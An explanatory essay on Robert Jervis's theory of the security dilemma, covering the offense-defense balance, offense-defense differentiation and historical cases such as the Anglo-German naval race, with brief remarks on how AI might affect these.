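# Telling Offense from Defense: Jervis's Theory of the Security Dilemma and Whether AI Could Change It

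## What the security dilemma is

The security dilemma is a situation in international politics in which many of the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe. It can arise even when no state wants war. For example, a government that fears invasion enlarges its army. Its neighbors cannot be sure what the larger army is for, so they enlarge theirs, and the first government may end up no safer than before and much poorer.

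John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. The definition used here comes from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why the problem is so much worse at some times and places than at others. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, ranked Jervis's article among the most important works on international relations of the preceding decades.

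### Anarchy

Both Herz and Jervis begin from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce agreements between them. Herz argued that groups living side by side without such an authority must worry about being attacked and dominated, so each gathers more power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. Because no group can ever feel entirely secure, the process has no natural end. Herz thought this held for individuals and groups of every kind, and he saw the nuclear standoff of his day as its extreme form.

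Jervis pointed out that a person within a country who fears burglars can put bars on the windows, avoid dark streets or move to a safer neighborhood without threatening anyone else. States have few such measures. They also have trouble making lasting promises. A government that is satisfied with what it has today cannot bind its successors, and leaders, values and opportunities change, so its neighbors have to consider what its army could do under later leaders.

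### Two games

Jervis used two games from game theory to show how states can fail to cooperate even when they would gain from it. In each game, a state either cooperates by keeping its arms low or defects by building them up.

The Stag Hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit will catch something he likes less, and the others will get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation is stronger, because each player most wants to defect while the other cooperates.

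| Outcome for a player | Equivalent in arms policy | Rank in the Stag Hunt | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both sides disarm | 1st | 2nd |
| The player defects alone | Armed against a disarmed rival | 2nd | 1st |
| Both defect | Arms race and a high risk of war | 3rd | 3rd |
| The player cooperates alone | Disarmed against an armed rival | 4th | 4th |

All the hunters would rather catch the stag together, but they may still end up with rabbits. One of them might misunderstand the situation, lack self-control, or suspect that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes cooperation less likely because it gives the others a reason to leave first. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a single round, defecting is therefore the only rational choice, even though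 both players would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Cooperation becomes possible if the same players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, and Jervis analyzed this repeated game in much the same way as the Stag Hunt.

Real officials rank outcomes like this. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain most by building a line to Seistan while Russia did nothing. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favored building. It left out the case in which neither side built, which would have cost nothing.

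### What makes cooperation more likely

Jervis only ranked the players' preferences, but we can use invented numbers to see when a player does better by cooperating than by defecting. Suppose that in a two-player Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 10 if both stay at their posts to trap the stag and 4 if both leave to chase rabbits. If only one leaves, he gets 8 and the hunter who stays gets −4. If p is the probability that the other hunter stays, then staying is worth 10p − 4(1 − p) on average and leaving is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Staying is better only when p is above 0.8, so cooperating requires a lot of trust in the other hunter.

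If misplaced trust does less harm, so that the worst outcome is worth 2 instead of −4, the required p drops to 0.5. If the worst outcome stays at −4 but the reward for being the only one to leave falls from 8 to 6, p has to exceed two-thirds. A player can also become more willing to cooperate without any change in the payoffs, by coming to expect the other side to cooperate.

Jervis thought the first of these, how much a state loses by cooperating alone, had the strongest effect on the security dilemma. A state that can survive being caught by surprise can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to every ambiguous sign. He contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could let minor disturbances on the Continent pass and stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared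 that revolutions abroad would spread, so if it waited for an aggressor to reveal himself, it might be too late to stop him. Jervis thought this difference in vulnerability largely explained why Austria interfered in its neighbors' affairs and Britain mostly did not.

A state gains less from exploiting a rival when conquered land would be expensive to garrison or hard to absorb, or when conquest would damage its reputation. Bismarck struggled to win other powers' cooperation after 1871 because they remembered his earlier wars. Inspection can improve each side's expectations of the other by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers. Dividing a large bargain into many small exchanges lets each side check the other's conduct before risking more. Direct reassurance can also help. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he also stressed to Kennedy that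 the Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States, which removed a reason for the Americans to strike first.

Making joint defection worse for both players also helps, up to a point. If it becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so the other must back down to prevent disaster.

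A state that follows the advice to become less vulnerable may do so by growing stronger than all its neighbors, and its safety then puts it in a position to threaten them.

### The British and German navies

Britain was in roughly that position before 1914. It depended on imports, including food, so it needed a navy that could keep the sea lanes open and defeat a blockade. As Jervis noted, a navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Any state with valuable shipping had to take into account what the fleet could do, whatever the British government intended.

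Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, granted much of this in his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907). A state supreme at sea, he wrote, is the neighbor of every country that ships can reach, and its power would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear". He also believed that Britain could not remain independent without that supremacy. As a political remedy, he proposed that Britain keep its trade free and defend the independence of weaker nations, which would make others more willing to accept its navy.

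In a draft memorandum of the Imperial Naval Office, *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), German planners judged that Germany could never do serious harm to British trade because Britain had too many ships and overseas bases. But Britain lacked an army to protect the homeland if its home fleet lost a battle. The planners reasoned that Germany would be secure once it had a battle fleet able to take on the home fleet and so expose Britain to that danger. The German fleet was then one-third as strong as the British, and the planned expansion would bring it to two-thirds. They expected Britain to fall behind because so much of its shipbuilding would go into replacing old vessels.

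So the German plan for safety was to make Britain unsafe. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, saw only the danger to Britain. He told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis called the British position half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to forget that they could already seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

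According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Germany then moved to three large ships a year under a 1906 law and four under a 1908 law. After a public scare in 1909, Britain responded with a massive building program. By then Germans feared an imminent British strike, while the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction. Talks on limiting the fleets, including the British war minister's visit to Berlin in 1912, failed because neither government would accept a deal that left it worse off. Britain entered the war with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26, so the planners of 1900 had misjudged badly.

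The case shows very well how a force built for protection can threaten others. It is a weaker example of two states that wanted only safety, because according to Bönker, Admiral Tirpitz, who designed the German strategy, also meant the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire. The race soured relations and left less room for diplomacy, but it did not cause the decision for war in 1914.

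### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

Tirpitz's mixed motives illustrate the distinction between status-quo and revisionist states, on which much of the theory depends. A status-quo state wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it felt safe, while a revisionist state wants to take something from others even when it is safe. Glaser prefers to call revisionist states "greedy", because terms such as "expansionist" and "aggressive" can also describe a state that expands out of fear.

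In practice, the line between aggressors and states that seek only security is less clear. Jervis (2001) observed in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that almost every state will improve its position at others' expense if doing so takes little sacrifice or danger. Aggressors differ in how much of both they will accept. Nazi Germany, for example, was willing to risk its own survival. Some states also attack in order to be safe. The French government of 1799 sought no new conquests, but it still threatened its neighbors because it believed that only an offensive could protect what the Revolution had already won.

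Whether a rival is frightened or greedy matters because the two call for opposite treatment. Jervis had set out the competing views in a 1976 book, and the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes them. In the spiral model, fear feeds competition. One state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behavior. The other becomes frightened or angry and more belligerent, the first concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. This model therefore recommends conciliation. In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack, so the recommendation is to refuse to yield. One state makes concessions hoping to satisfy another, which infers that more threats will bring more concessions. When the first state finally stands firm, the other may not believe it.

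Spirals are worst when leaders do not realize that they are frightening other states. Jervis quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson's testimony at the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance. Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, any Soviet objection would be an admission of guilt. But spirals can also occur when leaders understand the fear they cause. Glaser described the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, and a government that fully understands the dilemma may still have to arm against what a peaceful neighbor could become.

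A state that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces may therefore appease an aggressor or antagonize a state that wants only security. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Jervis judged that it "helped destroy Europe". He thought France's harder line in the 1920s might have added to the hostility France feared.

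A rival's conduct is limited evidence of its motives, since Jervis found that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Crowe faced this problem in 1907, when he asked whether the friction with Germany was a passing incident or a sign of deep opposition between the two countries. Western leaders faced it again in 1950, when they took North Korea's invasion of the South as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later evidence indicates that he approved the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Arguments about motives have continued even with hindsight. The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalled being stunned to realize that Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

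In Jervis's theory, two variables determine how dangerous this uncertainty is. The first, the offense-defense balance, is whether it is easier to take territory and destroy forces or to hold territory and protect forces. The second, offense-defense differentiation, is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those that would let it attack. Where they differ, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. Britain lacked this option before 1914 because any fleet that could guard its sea lanes could also be used to attack. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could make offensive and defensive forces much easier to tell apart.

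## What it means for attack or defense to have the advantage

In Jervis's sense, the offense has the advantage when taking territory is easier than holding it, and the defense has the advantage when holding it is easier. The terms describe kinds of fighting, so an invader can also benefit from a defensive advantage. In 1914 the German army invaded France and dug in, and the strength of the defense made it very hard for Britain and France to push it out. An invader benefits this way only if he can build good defenses quickly on captured land, since he can't use defenses that take years of peacetime work.

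A large advantage for attack or defense changes how much anarchy, the lack of an authority above states, matters. If attack has a large enough advantage, a state can be safe only by expanding. States that want nothing from their neighbors must then behave like aggressors, even if they would gladly accept a guarantee of safety instead. If defense has a large enough advantage, states of roughly equal size cannot conquer one another, and anarchy no longer forces them to put survival first.

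Jervis separated two questions about the offense-defense balance. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. The answers often go together, but the first matters most for arms races and the second for crises.

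### Arms races and the cost ratio

Let k be the number of dollars a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on offense. The defense has the advantage when k is below 1, and the offense has it when k is above 1.

The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 at first seemed to show a low k. Early analyses suggested that new missiles costing about $20,000 each could destroy a high proportion of the attacking vehicles and aircraft that the missile crews sighted. A tank cost $500,000, so if a defender had to buy ten missiles for each tank (an invented figure), k would be 0.4. Closer study of the war cast doubt on the early analyses, and Jervis declined to say whether conventional weapons then favored attack or defense.

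The value of k determines whether two states can be safe at the same time. Suppose they spend a and b on forces that can all either attack or defend. The first state is safe if a is at least k × b, and the second is safe if b is at least k × a. Both conditions hold when a/b lies between k and 1/k. If k is 0.5, either state can spend up to twice as much as the other without endangering it. If k is 2, each state would have to spend at least twice as much as the other, which is impossible.

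The balance between offense and defense also affects how an arms race develops. When the defense has the advantage, a state can restore its security after a rival's buildup by adding less than the rival did. The rival then responds with a still smaller addition, and the two settle into a stable balance. For example, suppose one side spends an extra $10 billion and each response is k times the previous one. Total new spending, in billions of dollars, is then 10 + 10k + 10k² + …, which converges to 10/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

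| k | First four additions | Total if the replies continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 | 50 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 | No limit |

Real governments do not reply by formula, and their budgets are limited. Jervis also added the condition that the states involved have reasonable ideas of how much security they need. If k is 0.8 but each government insists on a 50 percent safety margin, each reply is 1.2 times the last move, and a race that would have died out accelerates instead. The series also depends on every reply looking like a new threat. If the second state could answer with forces that were useless for attack, the exchange would end after one reply.

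### The incentive to strike first

Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide from fear of death, but he also said that even a government that did not want war would be unwise to let its enemy choose the moment if it was convinced that war was coming. When the offense has the advantage, two governments that both want peace can each reason this way in a crisis, knowing that the other may be doing the same. Jervis compared their position to that of a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon.

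The less superiority an attacker needs, the more it can gain by striking first. In an example from Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), a state outnumbered two to one launches a surprise attack and ends up outnumbering its enemy two to one. This reversal decides the war if a successful attack requires a superiority of only one and a half to one, but it means little if the attack requires three to one.

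Weapons that an enemy can easily destroy before their owner uses them add to the pressure to strike first. Bombers and missiles that are vulnerable only after launch do not, because a first strike cannot exploit that weakness.

The two questions can therefore have different answers. Imagine two states whose air forces park their planes in the open. Concrete shelters might cost much less than an attacker would have to spend to break through them, so k would be low. But until someone builds the shelters, whichever side attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground. The two states have little reason for an arms race but a strong reason to strike early in a crisis.

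Expecting short wars changes peacetime behavior too. A war that ends in weeks leaves no time to build weapons or find allies after it starts, so governments keep large forces ready and form alliances in advance. They also react to a neighbor's buildup before its purpose is clear. If wars are also frequent, leaders become quicker to read ambiguous acts as aggressive, and peaceful states more often arm against each other by mistake.

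### What governments believed in 1914 and 1939

Leaders act on what they believe about the balance, and they can be badly wrong. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and European governments expected the next one to be similar. Napoleon III had gone to war with Prussia in 1870 thinking he had plenty of time to bring in Austria as an ally. After he lost, other governments looked for near-permanent allies in peacetime. Defense budgets were high and rose sharply in response to other countries' increases, much as in Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, in which each side reacts to the other's arms.

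By 1914 both alliances believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization. Historians have long asked whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally. Jervis found the question partly misleading, because an early war looked like the best way to do either.

The navies were not under the same pressure during the crisis. Everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to attack a fleet in its harbor, so each navy prepared to defend itself. The comparison is useful because the governments and the quarrel were the same, and only the expected advantage differed.

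On land, trenches and machine guns soon gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and neither side would have given the other a reason to hurry. He acknowledged that some leaders had feared a terrible war, including Grey and the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. Keir Lieber went much further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), arguing that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway to dominate Europe. If Lieber is right, a mistaken faith in the offensive explains much less about 1914 than Jervis thought.

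Britain and France drew the opposite lesson from the trenches and expected the defense to keep its advantage, so they thought it safe to arm lightly and wait to see what Germany wanted. Their forces posed so little danger that a Germany content with its borders could have felt secure too. But Hitler wanted more territory, and Germany put its money and attention into finding a way around the stalemate. The result was the fast armored attack known as blitzkrieg.

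When war came in September 1939, the armies in the west hurried to defensive positions. The Allies might have attacked successfully while German forces were busy in Poland, but they never seriously considered it. Three months later the French prime minister described the front as a deadlock in which an attacker would suffer enormous casualties, but German armor broke through in the spring of 1940.

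So governments misjudged the balance before both world wars, in opposite directions. In 1914 they believed that attack had the advantage, which gave them reasons to hurry into war. Their belief in the 1930s that defense was stronger eased the security dilemma, but it also led the Allies to think that no sane German leader would risk trying to dominate the Continent.

### Geography and technology

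A defender usually fires from behind cover while the attacker crosses open ground, so anything that makes the crossing longer, slower or more exposed helps the defense. Oceans, mountains and large rivers do all three. A defender can bring his whole force up to a river, while the attacker's men can cross only a few at a time. Jervis thought that if all states were self-sufficient islands, small armies and modest shore defenses would be enough for nearly all of them.

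Empty or undeveloped land between rivals can have a similar effect. In 1903 the British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, valued Afghanistan because it had few roads and no railroads, which kept Russia from using its superior numbers against India. Popular loyalty also helps the defender. Invaders who push deep into a hostile country have longer supply lines and must leave troops behind as garrisons.

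States sometimes create barriers by agreement. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan would be too weak to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the American fleet would lack strong bases for attacking Japan. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but doing so might have left it open to a counterattack.

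Technology has moved the advantage back and forth. Strong fortresses helped defenders in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Europe. Firearms and artillery made old fortresses vulnerable from the end of the fifteenth century, and the defense regained much of its advantage in the seventeenth. The effect of an invention can depend on where armies use it. Balfour feared that railroads would carry a Russian army toward India, but Van Evera explained that they helped the defense on the western front in the First World War. Defenders could rush troops by rail to any threatened point, while invaders could not use the lines ahead because retreating troops destroyed the track and gauges differed between countries.

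### Nuclear retaliation

Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have the same political effect as a defensive advantage, even though no state can reliably defend its cities against a large nuclear attack. Attacking makes no sense if the victim can destroy the attacker in return. Each side needs second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, and both sides can have it at once.

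Both of Jervis's original questions then have reassuring answers. A state can offset its rival's spending on a disarming first strike by spending much less to protect its own retaliatory forces, for example by putting missiles on submarines, so k is far below 1. Jervis estimated that the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, much of it on insurance against very unlikely events. If both sides' retaliatory forces would survive, neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

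Deterrence is only partly equivalent to defense because it works only if the enemy believes that the threatened state will retaliate, while a wall protects a city whatever the enemy thinks. That belief is easy to sustain when a state's own survival is at stake and harder when the state has promised to protect a distant ally. Governments may also buy weapons to show resolve, even when they have no military need for them.

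### The dispute over measurement

By the 1980s scholars meant several different things when they said that attack or defense had the advantage. Jack Levy reviewed their work in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and found that some meant the ease of conquering territory, while others meant the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs relative to a defender, or the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis that is plausible under one meaning might be false, or true by definition, under another. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory. Nuclear weapons, for example, favor the offense if the test is whether a state can shield its people, but the defense if the test is whether anyone can profit from conquest.

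Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to save the concept by defining it more narrowly. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), they defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. This ratio is the inverse of k. If an attacker must spend $3 to overcome each $1 of defense, their ratio is 3 and k is one-third.

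They defined the balance for a particular pair of states, since the same tanks face different terrain on different borders. They counted nationalism, the size of forces and the usefulness of conquered resources along with technology and geography. They left out differences in the two states' wealth and military skill, and they assumed that both sides choose the best strategies available.

This last assumption separates the effects of technology from those of a general's blunders. It also makes the balance harder to observe, because real wars include blunders. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quoted, thought that a properly concentrated French armored reserve could have turned the German breakthrough of 1940 into a disaster for Germany. If so, the fall of France is weaker evidence for an offensive advantage than it seems. A measure based on optimal choices also does not predict what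 leaders will do when they misjudge the balance, as many did before both world wars.

Van Evera used a much wider definition. He called a period "offense dominant" when conquest was easier than usual, even if defending was still easier than attacking, which he thought was almost always true. He proposed measuring this by an aggressor's chance of conquering a state with comparable resources, or by the extra resources the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He counted popular government and diplomacy among the causes of offense dominance, along with weapons and terrain. A country is harder to conquer if its people are willing to wage guerrilla war or if an ally has promised to defend it.

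Van Evera used this definition to argue that easy conquest, or the belief in it, leads to war in ten ways, including preemption, secrecy, failed negotiations and faster arms races. His best evidence was Europe after 1789, where wars clustered in periods when leaders thought the offense was strong. He also used ancient China, where the number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth century and one by the late third. Restraints on warfare collapsed there as armies grew and siege engines improved.

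The Chinese case shows how a wide definition can become circular. Van Evera measured the growing power of the offense by the disappearance of states, but conquest is part of the violence he wanted that power to explain. He called the case a weak test himself, though his reason was that too little is known about ancient Chinese politics to rule out other causes. Richard Betts raised a related objection in *Must War Find a Way?* (1999), a review of the book that Van Evera had condensed into the article. Betts argued that once the balance includes alliances and political support, it becomes hard to distinguish from relative power in general.

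James Fearon questioned the prediction itself. He argued that if easy conquest means a loser may lose everything, leaders should be more careful about starting wars. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that there are very few historical examples of policymakers giving offense dominance as a reason for caution.

The concept is also ambiguous in newer fields. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds meanings such as the extent of damage and the difficulty or inconvenience of an operation. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, because the aim in either case is to push it further toward defense. That may be good advice for someone choosing which technologies to develop, but a government in a crisis still needs an answer to Jervis's second question to know whether it can safely wait.

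### What happens when both sides invest more

So far k has been fixed, but it may change as forces grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this using contest success functions, formulas that give each side's chance of winning based on what each has invested. They asked how an attacker's prospects change as investment in the conflict grows, rather than what one more dollar buys. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growth helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

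Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker breaks in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the chance of a break-in is 1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a break-in |
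|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Both sides search equally hard in every row. At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the attacker needs only one flaw and the defender has repaired very few. Later, the defender has repaired nearly all the flaws, so most of those the attacker finds no longer work.

Growth in the size of armies can similarly help the attacker up to a point and then help the defender. The mass armies of revolutionary France were large enough to advance past border forts without leaving most of their men behind to besiege the forts. By the First World War, as Van Evera noted, armies had grown so large that they covered the whole western front and left no flank to go around.

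The pattern does not always hold. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military scenarios, with some technologies, such as missiles, likely to favor the offense. Defenders also gain the later benefit only if they make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that attackers gain when they invest and companies neglect their cyber defenses.

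### Why an intermediate offensive advantage may be the worst

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. As the offensive advantage grows in this model, the states become worse off at first and then somewhat better off again. This result challenges the assumption in most of this literature that states are worse off the more the balance favors the offense.

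States do best when the defense has a strong advantage, because attacking is then so difficult that a small amount of arms is enough to deter it. When the offense has a strong advantage, war is likely, but it tends to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. The worst outcomes lie in between, where states must spend heavily on arms to deter attack and the wars that still happen are large. Invented numbers can illustrate this trade-off. Each state's expected loss is its arms spending plus the chance of war times the damage from war.

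| Balance | Arms spending | Chance of war | Cost of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defensive advantage | 5 | 5% | 100 | 10 |
| Intermediate offensive advantage | 25 | 30% | 100 | 55 |
| Strong offensive advantage | 15 | 80% | 25 | 35 |

Jervis had also expected wars to be quick and relatively bloodless when the offense has the advantage, but he thought this made them more tempting. Bressler and colleagues took into account both that war would be more likely and that each war would do less harm.

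How much better a quick war is than a long one depends on what the loser loses. Jervis observed that losing sovereignty does less harm when the two states share a culture or have compatible ideologies. For a people facing enslavement or massacre, a short war may be no better than a long one. In the invented example, if defeat were bad enough to raise the harm from the quick war from 25 to 60, the expected loss under a strong offensive advantage would rise to 63, and the U shape would disappear.

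Where the U shape does hold, shifting the balance toward defense can increase expected losses before it reduces them. With the numbers in the table, a shift from a strong to an intermediate offensive advantage raises each state's expected loss from 35 to 55. Only a further shift, to a strong defensive advantage, lowers it to 10.

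## How offensive and defensive forces can be told apart

A state that can defend itself cheaply may still frighten its neighbors if its forces could also attack them. The other variable in Jervis's theory, offense-defense differentiation, is whether the forces used to protect a state differ from those used to attack. He concluded that a defensive advantage can only ease the security dilemma, whereas differentiation "comes close to abolishing it".

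Suppose, for example, that a state faces a rival with $10 billion worth of tanks, and the cost ratio k is 2. If the state buys tanks, it needs $20 billion worth. The rival then needs $40 billion worth to be safe from those, and the race has no natural end. If the state buys $20 billion worth of forts and fixed guns instead, it is just as safe for the same money, but the rival is in no more danger than before and has no reason to respond by arming.

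States can still face threats when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. Attack may be so much cheaper than defense that a peaceful state buys tanks because it cannot afford forts. Aggressors can still conquer neighbors who defend themselves badly. And a state that has only defensive forces today may later develop aggressive aims and buy offensive ones.

Where defense is at least as strong as attack, Jervis expected three benefits. First, peaceful states can recognize one another, because they can buy forces that would be of little use to an aggressor. Second, they get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build and deploy offensive weapons, which usually takes a long time and is hard to hide. Its neighbors can therefore keep fewer arms until they see this happening. Third, if every state is content with what it has, they can all agree to ban weapons useful for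 attack. President Roosevelt told the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933 that if all nations gave up such weapons, "defenses automatically will become impregnable".

Governments already try to infer each other's intentions from their arms in this way. In January 1939 Mussolini told British prime minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but the same reasoning is often misleading. States tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, so a government may think a frightened neighbor has more arms than it needs and take the apparent excess as proof of aggression.

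### Tests for a defensive weapon

Jervis takes defense to mean essentially keeping the other side out of one's territory. A purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter the enemy's land, so the clearest sign of one is that it cannot move. A committee of military experts between the world wars likewise judged that arms that could not move under their own power, or could do so only after a long delay, were useful only for defending a state's territory. A country that relied on fortifications and immovable guns, with only enough soldiers to operate them, would give its neighbors little to fear.

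Russia's railroad gauge is an unusually pure example of a defensive measure. Russia built its tracks wider than those of its neighbors, which made it harder for an invading army to supply itself by rail, and also for a Russian army invading a neighbor.

Short range is a weaker sign of a defensive weapon than immobility because short-range fighters and antiaircraft missiles, unlike forts, can advance with an army. But they cannot reach deep into enemy territory. Jervis thought that Israel and the United States would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. Whether a range counts as short depends on geography, since an aircraft that could not cross an ocean might reach every city in a small neighboring country.

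Some forces are hard to use abroad for other reasons. Guerrillas need help from civilians, who are likely to give it only against a foreign invader. Citizen militias serve for short terms, take time to mobilize and may have little will to fight abroad. Medieval feudal armies were no good for conquest because they were disorderly and ready to go home when their short service ended. Jervis argued that alliances, too, are better suited to defense. Fear of a common enemy holds a coalition together better than hope of gain does, because the winners would quarrel over the spoils. Most great campaigns of expansion have been the work of a single dominant country.

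These properties can change. If guerrillas could fight as well abroad as at home, and it took ten soldiers to defeat each one, guerrilla warfare would be a very dangerous offensive weapon.

Weapons and plans that work only by surprise are almost always for attack, because a defender does not choose when the fighting starts. Many countries ban concealed weapons for this reason. A Philadelphia newspaper argued in the mid-nineteenth century that knives and sword canes were useless for defense, and that anyone who carried them had prepared himself for homicide.

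Tanks are harder to judge because they can help either side. Jervis handled them by asking what each side would need if the other had none. France would not have needed tanks in 1940 if Germany had had none, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, since they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. Attackers also have more need of mobile heavy artillery. A defender needs guns to stop advancing troops, but lighter ones will usually do because they do not have to smash fortifications.

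Very few weapons are useful only for attack, so in practice the question is usually whether a weapon's main use is attack or defense. Occasionally someone finds a way to limit a weapon to defense. Before the United States entered the First World War, for example, President Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight.

### Weapons, postures and intentions

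Antiaircraft missiles can support an attack, although they look defensive because they have to wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. The missiles protected advancing Egyptian troops from the Israeli air force.

In *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, Kasapoglu saw a similar problem in Ukraine's advance into the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024. He warned that fast-moving Ukrainian units would be exposed to a Russian counterattack if they outran their surface-to-air missiles. These missiles could therefore support an attack, but their short range limited how far an army could safely advance under them.

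Even forts can serve an aggressor. Forts built right on a frontier can shelter troops who are about to cross it, and Germany made this complaint about French forts in 1932. Hitler's own forts did not threaten France, but they made it harder for France to help other countries. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that the French army could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies.

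An aggressor may also want defenses to protect itself while it builds offensive forces, to guard one frontier while it attacks across another, or to fall back on if the war goes badly. A neighbor's new forts are therefore not very reassuring by themselves. A neighbor that had little besides forts would be reassuring, but to know that, a government has to look at the neighbor's posture, meaning all its forces, where it puts them and how it plans to use them.

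A posture is different again from an intention. A government that wants nothing from its neighbors may still need to be able to attack, and Jervis gave three conditions under which it would:

- Attack has such a large advantage that defensive forces would cost too much.
- The state expects to lose territory early in a war and will have to retake it.
- The state must be able to carry the war to the enemy, either because the enemy will make peace only if it loses territory or because the state has promised to attack if the enemy invades an ally.

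The need to retake territory has been the most disputed of these. Liddell Hart, a British strategist, answered it in 1932, as Biddle (1989) recounts in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*. He reasoned that if every country gave up tanks and heavy guns, no invasion could succeed, so no defender would need these weapons for a counterattack and only a would-be aggressor would lose by the ban. This argument holds if every country complies, but it doesn't help a defender that has already lost land to a country that cheated.

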